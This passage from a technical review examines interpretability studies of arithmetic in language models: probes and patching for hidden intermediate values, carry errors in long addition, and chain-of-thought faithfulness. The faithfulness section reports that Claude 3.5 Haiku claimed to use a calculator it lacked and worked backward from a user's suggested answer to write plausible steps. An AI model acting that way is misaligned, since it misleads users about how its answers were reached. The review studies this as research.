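$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_+ + D_-)$$

A fixed preference for sums would raise $D_+$ and lower $D_-$ by the same amount, so it cancels out. Merin then divides $I$ by $N$, the average share of the value that the problem needs.

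The published shares for Ouro-1.4B illustrate the calculation. This model runs its layers up to four times before each token, and some researchers hope that the extra passes can replace written steps. Merin gave it word problems about quantities $A$, $B$ and $C$ whose answers were $A + B - C$ or $A - B - C$. The unwritten result of the first step accounted for these shares of the remaining variance:

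| Problem | Share of $A+B$ | Share of $A-B$ | Lead of the needed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A + B - C$ | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| $A - B - C$ | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

So $I$ is 0.0045, $N$ is 0.007, and $I/N$ is about 0.64, or 0.63 before rounding.

To decide whether such a ratio is high enough, Merin built 420 sets of artificial activations that contained copies and generic mixtures but no computed value. The highest ratio among them was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get a threshold of 0.30, which none of 420 new artificial sets exceeded. Ouro's ratio exceeds the threshold, even when Merin accounts for carrying and borrowing. But the signal makes up less than 1% of the remaining variance, and it could also come from a combination of the answer and the last number in the problem. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, which leaves 47. The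 intermediate result, 60, also equals 47 + 13, so the test can't distinguish an activation that holds the intermediate result from one that holds the answer combined with the last number.

The last test checks whether the model uses the value. Like Feucht and colleagues in their work on Llama, Merin patches an activation along only a few directions, here the ones that distinguish the values of b. Merin first removes the directions that carry a copied digit. Before the written solution, a patch that still includes those directions changes the b that Qwen2.5-7B later writes in 30% of pairs, compared with 2% once they are removed. For Ouro, patches along the directions of the intermediate result changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Although this effect is too large to dismiss, it doesn't show that the model uses the result, because it is still small.

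### How the tests perform where the answer is known

Tests this strict might reject every value, so Merin also ran them on values that the model certainly uses. One token before Qwen2.5-7B writes b, the copy-controlled patch made it write the other problem's b in 61% of pairs. At the written digit of b, which the model reads again four tokens later, the patch changed a in 81% of pairs. Random directions had no effect in either case. These controls are easy to pass, as Merin acknowledges, because the patched value is either the next token or the current one.

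A harder control uses a value that the model never writes. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the city's name, replacing the directions for the country with those from a prompt about another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs, close to the 85% for replacing the whole activation. At the last token of the prompt, neither replacement changed the answer, although a simple readout identified the country with an accuracy of at least 0.92 from layer 12 on. A probe would have found the country at both tokens, but only patching showed that the model uses it at the city's name and not at the last token.

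This success may not carry over to arithmetic. The country signal was strong and hardly overlapped with the copied name, so removing the copy left 99% of that signal in place. In the first experiment in which Qwen answered the arithmetic problems directly, removing the copy and the answer left only 35 to 54% of b's directions, too little for the test to work reliably.

The operation swap has a weaker record. Merin's original version compared probe accuracies and failed to detect b one token before the model wrote it. Random functions of the two digits could already be read with an accuracy of 0.99 or more by then, so the correct function couldn't stand out. A later version, based on variance, passed two new controls, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B. Merin added the Mistral control after a smaller Qwen model proved too inaccurate to test, but had already settled on the calculation.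 In small transformers trained for the purpose, the later version detected the value wherever it was present, whether or not the model used it there, so a positive result shows at most that a value is present.

### Direct answers without a written solution

Merin repeated Kudo and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and got somewhat higher accuracies before the model wrote its solution, 0.64 for b and 0.32 for a. The activations contained more than copies at every position tested. But the operation swap was inconclusive at all of them, and the difference of the digits accounted for more variance than their sum, even when the problem asked for the sum. These results don't show that b was absent, because in the controls the same pattern occurred three tokens before the model wrote b.

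In the most informative experiment, which used no probes or special directions, Merin had the model answer immediately. The model solved 69% of problems this way, and Merin kept only pairs in which it solved both. Five tokens separate the equation for b from the position where the model produces the answer: a semicolon, the question's letter and question mark, and the "a" and "=" of the line that the model completes. If the model computes b while reading and carries it forward through these tokens, replacing their activations at every layer should replace b.

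Take these two problems, which have the same answer:

$$9 - (4+3) = 2, \qquad 7 - (4+1) = 2$$

The first problem has b = 7 and the second has b = 5. Suppose we run the model on the first problem but replace the activations at the five tokens with those from the second. The model can still read the 9 from the prompt. If the five tokens carry b, it should compute 9 − 5 = 4, which is not the answer to either problem.

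The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. As a check, Merin replaced the activations at the digit that differs between the two problems (the 3 in this example), and the model gave the predicted answer in 88 to 90% of pairs. The method can therefore detect the effect, and for these problems the model doesn't carry $b$ on its own past the equation. Within the equation, replacing the activations at the second digit gave the predicted answer in 6% of pairs that differed only in the first digit and in $k$, so the model may combine the digits there to a small extent.

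The design has a blind spot. Because both problems have the answer 2, the experiment can't detect a finished answer that the model carries forward. Merin added it after a review of a draft raised this point, using pairs that share the first number but have different answers, such as 9 − (4 + 3) = 2 and 9 − (4 + 1) = 4:

| Activations replaced | Predicted answer, pairs with equal answers | Predicted answer, pairs with different answers |
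|---|---|---|
| The digit that differs | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
| All five tokens in between | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |
| Only the "=" before the answer | not reported | 5.4–5.8% |
| The other four tokens | not reported | 1.1–2.0% |

The 8% result is inconclusive because Merin had decided in advance to count 10% or more as evidence that the tokens carry something the model uses, and less than 2% as evidence against it. In these pairs, the model would give the predicted answer whether the five tokens carried the answer, b together with the 9, or only copies of the digits together with the 9. Merin found in an unplanned analysis that most of the effect comes from the "=" directly before the answer. The model has arguably begun to answer at that point, so the result fits the view that it computes little while reading. Alternatively, a weak version of the answer may exist slightly earlier than Kudo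 and colleagues claim.

The calculation happens late in the model. Replacing the digits' activations had a large effect up to layer 22 of 28 and almost none after layer 23. By then, the activation at the answer position already determined the answer in most pairs. Within these few layers, the model could first compute b and then a, which would resemble the intermediate results found with the logit lens in Llama 3.2 3B. It could also have learned a table that maps the three digits directly to the answer. Merin's experiments show that the model doesn't compute b in advance, but they can't rule out that it computes b within these layers.

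### When the model writes its steps

Kudo and colleagues made their claim about models that write out a solution, and Merin's tests can't settle it for those models. In Kudo and colleagues' format, the solution repeats the equation for b, so the model can compute b again from the digits there. In a small check with 40 pairs, replacing whole activations in the prompt, from layer 12 on, never changed the b that the model wrote. The model could still have computed b earlier, because the check would miss this if the model computed b again while writing the solution.

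Merin also tried a shorter format in which the model writes b directly, as in "b = 5, a = 6". Replacing the whole activation at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit also changed it in 96%, while replacing b's own directions without the copied digit changed it in 2%. The simplest explanation is that the model takes the digit from the prompt and adds when it is about to write the result. But 2% is slightly more than random directions achieve, and the operation swap had not shown that b was present at the end of its equation.

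The evidence is also narrow. Merin registered most of the experiments before running them and published the code, but tested only one of Kudo and colleagues' nine models, on one of their five kinds of problem. For that model, Merin's results on direct answers agree with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the model hasn't worked out b by the time it finishes reading the problem, although their probes could not have established this.

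## Carried digits in long addition, and the errors they explain

Each of Merin's test problems had one unwritten intermediate result. Long addition can require a carry in nearly every column, and each carry is such a result. Researchers can calculate the correct carries in advance, and a wrong carry produces a recognisable error in the answer, so long addition is a good place to look for the internal cause of a wrong step.

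Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the operands' digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry into it, with $c_0 = 0$. The column sum $r_i$, the output digit $s_i$ and the next carry are

$$r_i = a_i + b_i, \qquad s_i = (r_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{r_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the last brackets mean rounding down. For 478 + 356 = 834, this gives:

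| Column | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 6 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Without the carry into the tens column, that column's total falls from 13 to 12, so its output digit becomes 2. The column still carries 1 to the hundreds, so the answer is 824, in which the tens digit is one too low and the other digits are correct.

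Language models normally write the answer from the left, so a model must account for the carry from the tens column before it writes the 8 in 834. This is hardest when a column sums to 9, because it then carries only if it receives a carry. For example, nothing carries in 478 + 321 = 799, but in 478 + 322 = 800 the units column carries, which makes the tens column carry too and changes the first digit from 7 to 8.

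Commercial models make mistakes in these cases. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. They call a mistake a "close carry" error if the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or one too low and that column totals 10. For example, starting the answer to 478 + 322 with a 7 instead of an 8 is a close carry error, because the tens column totals 10 with the carry from the units. Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors. Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. All three models date from 2025.

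### Small transformers trained only to add

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) gave the first detailed account of carrying. It studied a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with three attention heads trained on five-digit sums. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the first head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries. The second detects whether the next column to the right carries or sums to 9, and the third detects whether the column after that carries. Ablating the first head raised the average loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

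Because this model uses digits from at most two columns to the right, Quirke and Barez predicted that it would fail when a carry has to travel further, as in 445 + 555 = 1000, and then confirmed that it does. They did not test their claim that the MLP combines the three results by looking them up in a memorised table.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) followed up in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* with two-layer models that reached over 99.999% accuracy on five-digit sums, compared with about 99% for the one-layer model. The new models sort columns into three types: those that certainly carry (a sum of 10 or more), those that might (9) and those that can't (8 or less). They then use the columns further right to settle the uncertain ones before writing the first digit. The researchers reached this explanation after rejecting two other hypotheses. They later found the same steps in 15 more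 models for sums of 5 to 15 digits, although they were searching specifically for those steps.

### The carry potential in Qwen3-4B

Nobody has mapped carrying in this detail in general language models, which learn addition from text along with everything else. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, published at ICML) is the most thorough attempt to connect their carrying to their errors. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, where the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so no error could result from an earlier one.

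They propose that the model doesn't store the carry as a whole number but estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential. In the notation above, it is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{r_{i-j}}{10^{\,j}}, \qquad c_i = \lfloor \Phi_i \rfloor$$

For the hundreds column of 478 + 356, the potential is 12/10 + 14/100 = 1.34. This equals the sum of the parts to the right of that column, 78 + 56 = 134, divided by 100. Rounding it down gives the carry, 1. For 478 + 321 the potential is 0.99, and for 478 + 322 it is 1.00, so a tiny error in the estimate would change the first digit.

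Wen and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer's activation just before the model writes the fifth digit of the answer:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the written digit is correct | 82.4% |

The carry results are weaker evidence of computation than they look. The potential is a weighted sum of digits in the prompt, so a linear probe could calculate it from copies of those digits even if the model hadn't. The last digit of the column sum is better evidence, as remainders were in Merin's tests.

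Wen and colleagues mapped the activations in two dimensions and found a cluster for each output digit, subdivided by the incoming carry. Activations with the same column sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, a column sum of 1 gives an output of 1, 2 or 3 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. The activations for most errors lie between clusters, as if the model had stopped partway along such a path. Two-dimensional maps can distort distances, but the researchers found the same ordering in the original activations.

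### From a wrong digit to a wrong carry

To link an error to a carry, Wen and colleagues assume that the model gets the column sum right. If the output digit is one too low, they infer that the internal carry was one too small, and if it is one too high, that the carry was one too large. In the answer 824, for example, a column sum of 12 and an output digit of 2 imply an internal carry of 0. At the fifth digit, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were off by one and so fit this rule. But Wen and colleagues count all of these as carry errors by definition, without measuring the carry.

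The researchers checked the assumption with a nonlinear probe for the column sum. The probe was 89% accurate on a set in which half the answers were wrong, so it must have been right on at least 79% of the wrong answers. This supports the assumption for most errors, although a nonlinear probe could have computed the sum itself from digits the model had only copied.

The best evidence is where the errors occur. Suppose the model's estimate of the potential has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

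$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a normal variable lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Errors should be common when the potential is near a whole number and rare in between. Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors follow this curve quite closely ($R^2$ = 0.80) with $\sigma$ at about 0.05. If the same noise applied to the short sums above, a potential of 0.99 would give a wrong carry 42% of the time. The potential for the tens column in 478 + 356 is 1.4, eight standard deviations from the nearest error, so the model would almost never answer 824.

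Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT show similar curves. In Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rises to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five.

This is a good account of which digits the model gets wrong, but the curve is based only on the problems and answers, so it can't show that the model computes a continuous potential. A model that sorts columns into types would also fail mainly near whole numbers, where it has to follow a carry through columns that sum to 9. Wen and colleagues found the same curve in one of Quirke and colleagues' small addition-only transformers when it was only partly trained.

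### Steering and correcting the digit

Wen and colleagues also steered the final layer. For column sums ending in 3, they took the direction from the average activation for "output 4, carry 1" to the average for "output 5, carry 2" and moved individual activations along it. A wrong 5 with a potential of 1.96 became a 4 after a push of 0.1, while a correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 needed a push of 0.5. This order matches the prediction, but the researchers show only four cases. The direction also runs between two output digits, so a push this close to the output could change the answer by favouring one digit over the other without changing any carry. Cases where the two digits were nearly tied would then switch first.

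Another experiment checked each digit with two probes, one for the column sum and one for the potential. If no plausible carry could explain the digit, the check replaced it with the one the probes implied. This corrected 30% of the wrong digits and preserved 98% of the right ones, raising accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter version of the check, supplying the true carry instead of the probe's estimate raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The probes therefore read the carry less reliably than the column sum.

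Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often retains the correct information when it writes a wrong digit. "Often" seems too strong, because a probe trained directly on the correct digit recovered it in only 32% of these cases. The corrections also happen outside the model, so they show what a probe can extract but not what the model used.

### Written column addition before and after further training

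When a model writes out the columns, it can also write down the carry. The preprint *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The first was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The second was also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, and the third was then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check.

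Dalton trained linear probes on the first and last checkpoints. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, and the other figures are averages over all layers:

| Value and position | Baseline | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry, end of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Incoming carry, two-thirds through the solution | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
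| Incoming carry, final answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Result digit, end of the prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Result digit, two-thirds through the solution | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

Copied digits alone could produce this pattern, since a linear probe can compute a carry from them but not a result digit. The failure to read result digits is weak evidence that they are absent, because each probe was trained on at most 192 problems. The failure is also consistent with the Qwen results, as those probes read the activation immediately before the model wrote the digit.

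Dalton cautions that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the carry, and three interventions failed to show that it does. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions. Distributed alignment search, the method that moved sums between prompts in Llama, produced the answer expected from a swapped carry in 1.6% of pairs for the first checkpoint and 12.5% for the last. Patching eight whole activations before the target column never produced that answer in 64 pairs. These tests could still have missed a carry that the model spreads over more tokens or layers.

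The clearer change with training was in the written solutions. Dalton gave the first and last checkpoints their own and each other's solutions to 100 problems. With the first checkpoint's solutions, the first checkpoint was 89% accurate and the last was 91% accurate. With the last checkpoint's solutions, the first was 96% accurate and the last was 95% accurate. On ten problems that both checkpoints could answer without any steps, the first had written a solution ending in a wrong answer. Given that solution, the first checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the last repeated it seven times.

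It is less clear whether later training makes written steps more useful to the model that writes them. On problems where the models finished both kinds of response, writing a solution raised the last checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. But on a common set of problems, this gain was not significantly larger than the first checkpoint's. The last checkpoint also often failed to finish its solutions to six-digit problems, and the comparison excludes these unfinished solutions.

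To test whether the model used the carries it wrote down, Dalton blocked its attention to parts of its solution. Blocking only the statement that applied a carry lowered accuracy little more than blocking a random statement. When Dalton also blocked the preceding statement, which had produced the carry, the last checkpoint's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when a random pair was blocked. Other digits changed as well, so the missing carry can't explain the whole drop.

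### One wrong answer, several possible causes

The evidence linking a carry to a wrong digit is strongest in Quirke and Barez's one-layer model, where the mechanism predicted the failure. In Qwen3-4B, the carry potential predicts which digits are at risk, but nobody has shown that the model's internal carry was wrong when it wrote a wrong digit. A convincing test would take a problem the model gets wrong, replace only the carry inside the model, and show that this corrects the affected digit without changing the others. Dalton's swaps resemble this test, but they used problems chosen to change the carry in a controlled way, and they did not work reliably.

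An internal readout can also suggest a dropped carry when there is no mistake. One of Dalton's solutions contains the step 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 and continues with 15, but the Jacobian lens ranked 14 above 15 just before the result in every checkpoint.

A further difficulty is that column addition is only one correct method. Someone can also add 478 and 356 as

$$478 + 300 = 778, \qquad 778 + 50 = 828, \qquad 828 + 6 = 834$$

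Getting 818 instead of 828 in the second step leads to 824, the same answer as dropping the carry from the units. The tens digit would be off by one in both cases, but the error in the second step would have nothing to do with the carry from 8 + 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of a sum's size could likewise be ten too low without a separate carry being dropped.

Even a model that works in columns may not need to store the carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which studies models that can fill in an answer's digits in different orders, points out that the carry into a column can be inferred from a correct answer digit in the column to its right. If the operands in that right-hand column sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means the column carried, and a 9 means it did not. A probe that finds no stored carry in such a model therefore doesn't show a fault. Researchers need to know which method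 a model is using before they call an internal value wrong, and a word problem usually allows more correct methods than a sum does.

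## Whether written solution steps match the internal computation

A model's written solution steps show which method it used only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. This explanation was not faithful, but the model wrote it after answering, whereas the steps in a chain of thought come before the answer.

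A written step can be unfaithful because the model doesn't use it afterwards. Dalton tested for this by blocking a model's attention to the carries it had written. A step can also be unfaithful because the model got the result by a different method from the one it describes. To detect this mismatch, researchers have to examine the computation just before the model writes the result.

### A real calculation and an apparent guess

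Lindsey and colleagues did this for three of Haiku's solutions, using the same kind of attribution graph as for 36 + 59. In one, the model needs the square root of 0.64, which it can get from the square root of 64:

$$\sqrt{0.64} = \frac{\sqrt{64}}{\sqrt{100}} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

The graph shows that Haiku gets its answer from the square root of 64, so Lindsey and colleagues count this solution as faithful. For such a familiar root, Haiku may be doing little more than recalling that 8 × 8 is 64.

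In the other two solutions, Haiku needs cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. With the angle in radians, a person would subtract 3,727 full turns of 2π, leaving about 5.568, and then take the cosine, which is about 0.755. The subtraction has to be very precise, because an error of only 0.0001 in the value used for 2π would change the remaining angle by 0.37.

When the prompt suggested no answer, Haiku gave a value and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making up an answer without caring whether it is true.

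This conclusion depends on finding no evidence of a calculation, and attribution graphs miss part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku could be doing something they can't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. The cosine of a random angle is within 0.1 of 1 or −1 about 29% of the time, but within 0.1 of 0 only 6% of the time. A model that had learned this could guess better than chance without calculating anything from 23423.

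### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the third solution, Haiku has to multiply the cosine by 5, and the prompt says that the user worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku writes that the cosine is 0.8. The graph indicates that it got this number by solving the problem in reverse:

$$5x = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

Features for "4" come from the user's suggestion. Features for "5" come both from the prompt and from Haiku's own words "Multiplying this by 5". These features, together with features for dividing by 5, lead to features that represent 4/5 as 0.8, and then to features for saying "8". In the graph, the suggested final answer leads to the cosine, which reverses the order of the written solution. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

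Checking the written number would not have revealed that the step was unfaithful, because the true cosine in radians is also 0.8 to one decimal place.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed its main groups of features one at a time, and each time the features further along the path became less active. Suppressing the "say 8" features made answers beginning with 8 less likely, which the label almost implies. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the answer away from 0.8, which is more informative because a real calculation of cos(23423) would not depend on the user's suggestion or on a later multiplication.

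The researchers also varied the suggested answer in both the cosine and square-root prompts. In the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote steps that ended at the answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, it always gave 8 as the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer, although its written steps sometimes included second-guessing.

Anyone who can prompt a model can run this second test without extracting features. The test shows that the cosine solution follows the suggestion, and the graph shows how. Haiku wrote a cosine that makes the product equal 4, so the solution is harder to recognise as unfaithful than if it had written an arbitrary cosine and stated that the product was 4.

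The reported interventions concern the 0.8, so they don't show whether Haiku then calculated the final 4 from 0.8 or copied it from the user. One of the two problems is easy for the model and the other is practically impossible, so they also don't show what Haiku would do with a suggested answer to a hard problem that it can solve.

Lindsey and colleagues present the examples as a proof of concept and describe them as somewhat artificial. They had a clear guess about what they would find, so the experiment doesn't show that someone checking a solution without one would notice the reversal. They also can't explain why Haiku attends to the suggested answer. They speculate that features for using hints or for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) may be involved. They can't test this with their graphs, which treat the model's attention patterns as fixed.

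### Moving features between prompts in two Pythia models

Three solutions are too few to show whether chains of thought are faithful in general. Chen, Plaat and van Stein studied the question on a larger scale in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), using up to 1,000 pairs of prompts per condition. They conclude that a chain of thought "enhances faithful reasoning, but only in sufficiently large models".

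Chen and colleagues compared two open models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion), on word problems from GSM8K. They presented each problem both on its own and after three worked examples with detailed solution steps, using the same examples every time. They call these the NoCoT and CoT conditions, for "chain of thought".

For each prompt, they recorded the layer 2 residual stream at the last token. They chose an early layer because earlier research had found SAE features there easier to interpret. They trained separate SAEs for the two conditions, with dictionaries four and eight times the size of the activation.

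They then transferred features from the prompt with examples to the prompt without them. Let $h_{\text{CoT}}$ and $h_{\text{NoCoT}}$ be the SAE codes for the same problem in the two conditions, and let $S$ be the set of features to transfer. The patched code is

$$h_{\text{patch}}[i] = \begin{cases} h_{\text{CoT}}[i] & \text{if } i \in S \\ h_{\text{NoCoT}}[i] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The SAE's decoder turns this code back into an activation, and the rest of the model runs on it. To choose $S$, the researchers ranked the features by how much their values differed between the two codes and took the top $K$. Suppose the code is (2, 0, 1, 0) without examples and (0, 3, 1, 0.5) with them. The second feature differs most, so patching one feature gives (2, 3, 1, 0). The first feature differs second most, so patching two gives (0, 3, 1, 0).

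The outcome they measured was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer})$$

In Pythia-2.8B, patching the top 20 features usually raised the log-probability of the correct answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (Chen, 2025), the master's thesis that preceded the paper, reports that with the smaller dictionary, patching two features raised it by over 2.5, and the gain fell to about 1.8 as more features were patched. With the larger dictionary, the gain started above 3.2 and levelled off at about 2.4. If these are natural logarithms, a gain of 2.5 makes the correct answer about 12 times as likely.

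Pythia-70M showed no such benefit. Patching 20 features raised the log-probability about as often as it lowered it, by as much as 30 in either direction. Patching more features lowered the average by up to 8 with the smaller dictionary and up to 3 with the larger one.

As a control, Chen and colleagues patched randomly chosen features. In Pythia-2.8B, these often worked better than the top-ranked ones. Their example is an increase in the model's "confidence" from 1.2 to 4.3. These numbers can't be probabilities or log-probabilities, so they are presumably gains in log-probability. The researchers infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, and that ranking by difference misses some of them.

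They also patched in the other direction, from the prompt without examples to the one with them, and report that this had little effect in the larger model. In Pythia-70M with the larger dictionary, however, two features raised the log-probability by about 3. This increase is as large as the main result for Pythia-2.8B, but the features came from a prompt with no solution steps.

### Sparsity and interpretability scores

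Chen and colleagues also examined whether worked examples make the model's activations sparser and its features easier to interpret. They defined sparsity as the share of numbers in the activations that are close to zero. For $T$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token, this is

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{T d} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|x_{t,j}| > \epsilon\,\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small threshold and the bracket counts 1 if the number exceeds it. Activations were sparser with the worked examples in both models, and the difference was greater in Pythia-2.8B.

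This measure covers every token in the prompt. When the prompt includes worked examples, much of it is the same example text for every problem, so the comparison is partly between different texts. The measure also depends on scale. If every number in an activation were halved, more of them would fall below the threshold, although the pattern would be the same. The change would hardly affect the model, because it rescales its activations before each layer uses them.

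For interpretability, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The language model then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations, so a perfect description would score 1. The averages for 50 features per condition were:

| Model | With worked examples | Without | p-value of the difference |
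|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.935 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.056 | −0.013 | 0.004 |

The difference in Pythia-2.8B is statistically significant, but both scores are very low. A correlation of 0.056 explains about 0.3% of the variance, so the typical description predicted almost nothing about its feature. A few features scored around 0.6, and these probably account for much of the difference.

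The training data may be part of the reason. If the researchers trained the SAEs only on the last token of each prompt, as their description suggests, each SAE had about 7,500 activations to learn from, fewer than the 10,240 features in the smaller dictionary for Pythia-2.8B.

### Reasoning or prompt format

The biggest problem with the conclusion about faithfulness is that the experiment doesn't examine any steps the model writes. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The only solution steps at that point are in the three worked examples, which are about other problems. So the experiment tests how reading worked examples affects the model, not whether the model's own steps reflect its computation.

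Layer 2 is also too early for most of the relevant computation. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers like Pythia-2.8B, doesn't compute even a simple sum until layer 18. Pythia-2.8B is therefore unlikely to have worked out any part of a word problem by layer 2. Features there are more likely to represent the last token and the kind of text around it. The two prompts may also end with different tokens, since the one with examples ends in "A:" and the other contains only the problem.

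A change in format could raise the probability of the correct answer without any improvement in reasoning. For an answer that is a single token,

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{number next}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{number next})$$

Suppose that without examples the model gives a 5% chance to a number coming next, and that 2% of this goes to the correct number, which then has a probability of 0.1%. If the patched features signal only that an answer is due, they might raise the chance of a number to 60% and leave the correct number's 2% share unchanged. The correct number's probability would rise to 1.2%, a gain of $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$ in log-probability. That would match the reported effect, although the model would be no better at choosing the right number. The wrong numbers would gain just as much log-probability, so measuring some of them as well would have been a simple check.

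The gain may not come from the transferred features. The SAE's decoder produces the patched activation, which therefore contains the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the new features, whereas the baseline comes from the unpatched model. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to decode the original code without exchanging any features and measure how much that alone changes the answer. Neither the paper nor the thesis describes this control.

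The results with random features make this a serious possibility. In a sparse code, most features are zero in both conditions, and exchanging one zero for another does nothing. If 100 of 10,240 features were active in either condition, two features chosen at random would both be inactive 98% of the time. Any gain from such a patch would have to come from the decoding, which happens whichever features are chosen. This would also explain why patching more than two features doesn't increase the gain. The argument is weaker if the researchers drew the random features only from those active with the worked examples. They describe the features this way in the results, but in the methods section they write that they drew them from the full dictionary.

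It is also unclear which SAE the researchers used for patching. They trained one for each condition but refer to a single encoder when they describe the patching. Separately trained SAEs have independent feature numbering, so feature 17 in one does not correspond to feature 17 in the other. If each prompt went through the SAE for its condition, the patch combined unrelated features.

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports either model's accuracy on GSM8K, with or without worked examples, but it is probably very low. Even Pythia-6.9B, which is more than twice as large as Pythia-2.8B, got almost a quarter of Kantamneni and Tegmark's two-number sums wrong, and GSM8K problems are much harder. A correct answer can become 12 times as likely and still be far less likely than a wrong one, so the reported gains are compatible with the model solving no additional problems. If a model rarely solves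 these problems, there is little successful reasoning for its written steps to reflect.

The contrast between the two models is also weak evidence about the effect of model size. Layer 2 is about a third of the way through Pythia-70M's six layers, but a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B. The smaller model therefore has few layers left after the patch to recover from a distorted activation, which could explain its erratic results just as well as a lack of reasoning features.

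Chen and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They patched only the last token, did not follow effects through the reasoning process, and tested no model larger than 2.8 billion parameters. They also write that a chain of thought is not sufficient for logically faithful reasoning, which is more cautious than their main conclusion. Their results support an even narrower claim, that worked examples change the early activations of Pythia-2.8B and that patching these activations makes the correct answer more likely. The experiment doesn't identify why this happens.

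Two further comparisons would help identify the reason. The first would use examples in the same question-and-answer format that give only final answers. If their features raised the probability as much, the steps would not be responsible. The second would take the features from a different problem with the same worked examples. These features should help equally if they represent the format, but should not help if they carry reasoning about the other problem. In larger models too, a feature that seems to represent reasoning may respond only to the vocabulary of worked solutions.

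## Features for reasoning in models trained to think at length, and tests that challenge them

Reasoning models are a better place than Pythia to look for features of reasoning, because they solve hard problems and write long solutions before answering. They often try several approaches and return to earlier steps. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, is the usual example. Words like "wait" and "alternatively" are common in its solutions, and several groups have searched for features linked to these words. The groups disagree about whether these features represent reasoning or only the words that accompany it.

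Most of the experiments use distilled models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by R1.

### Finding features through ten words

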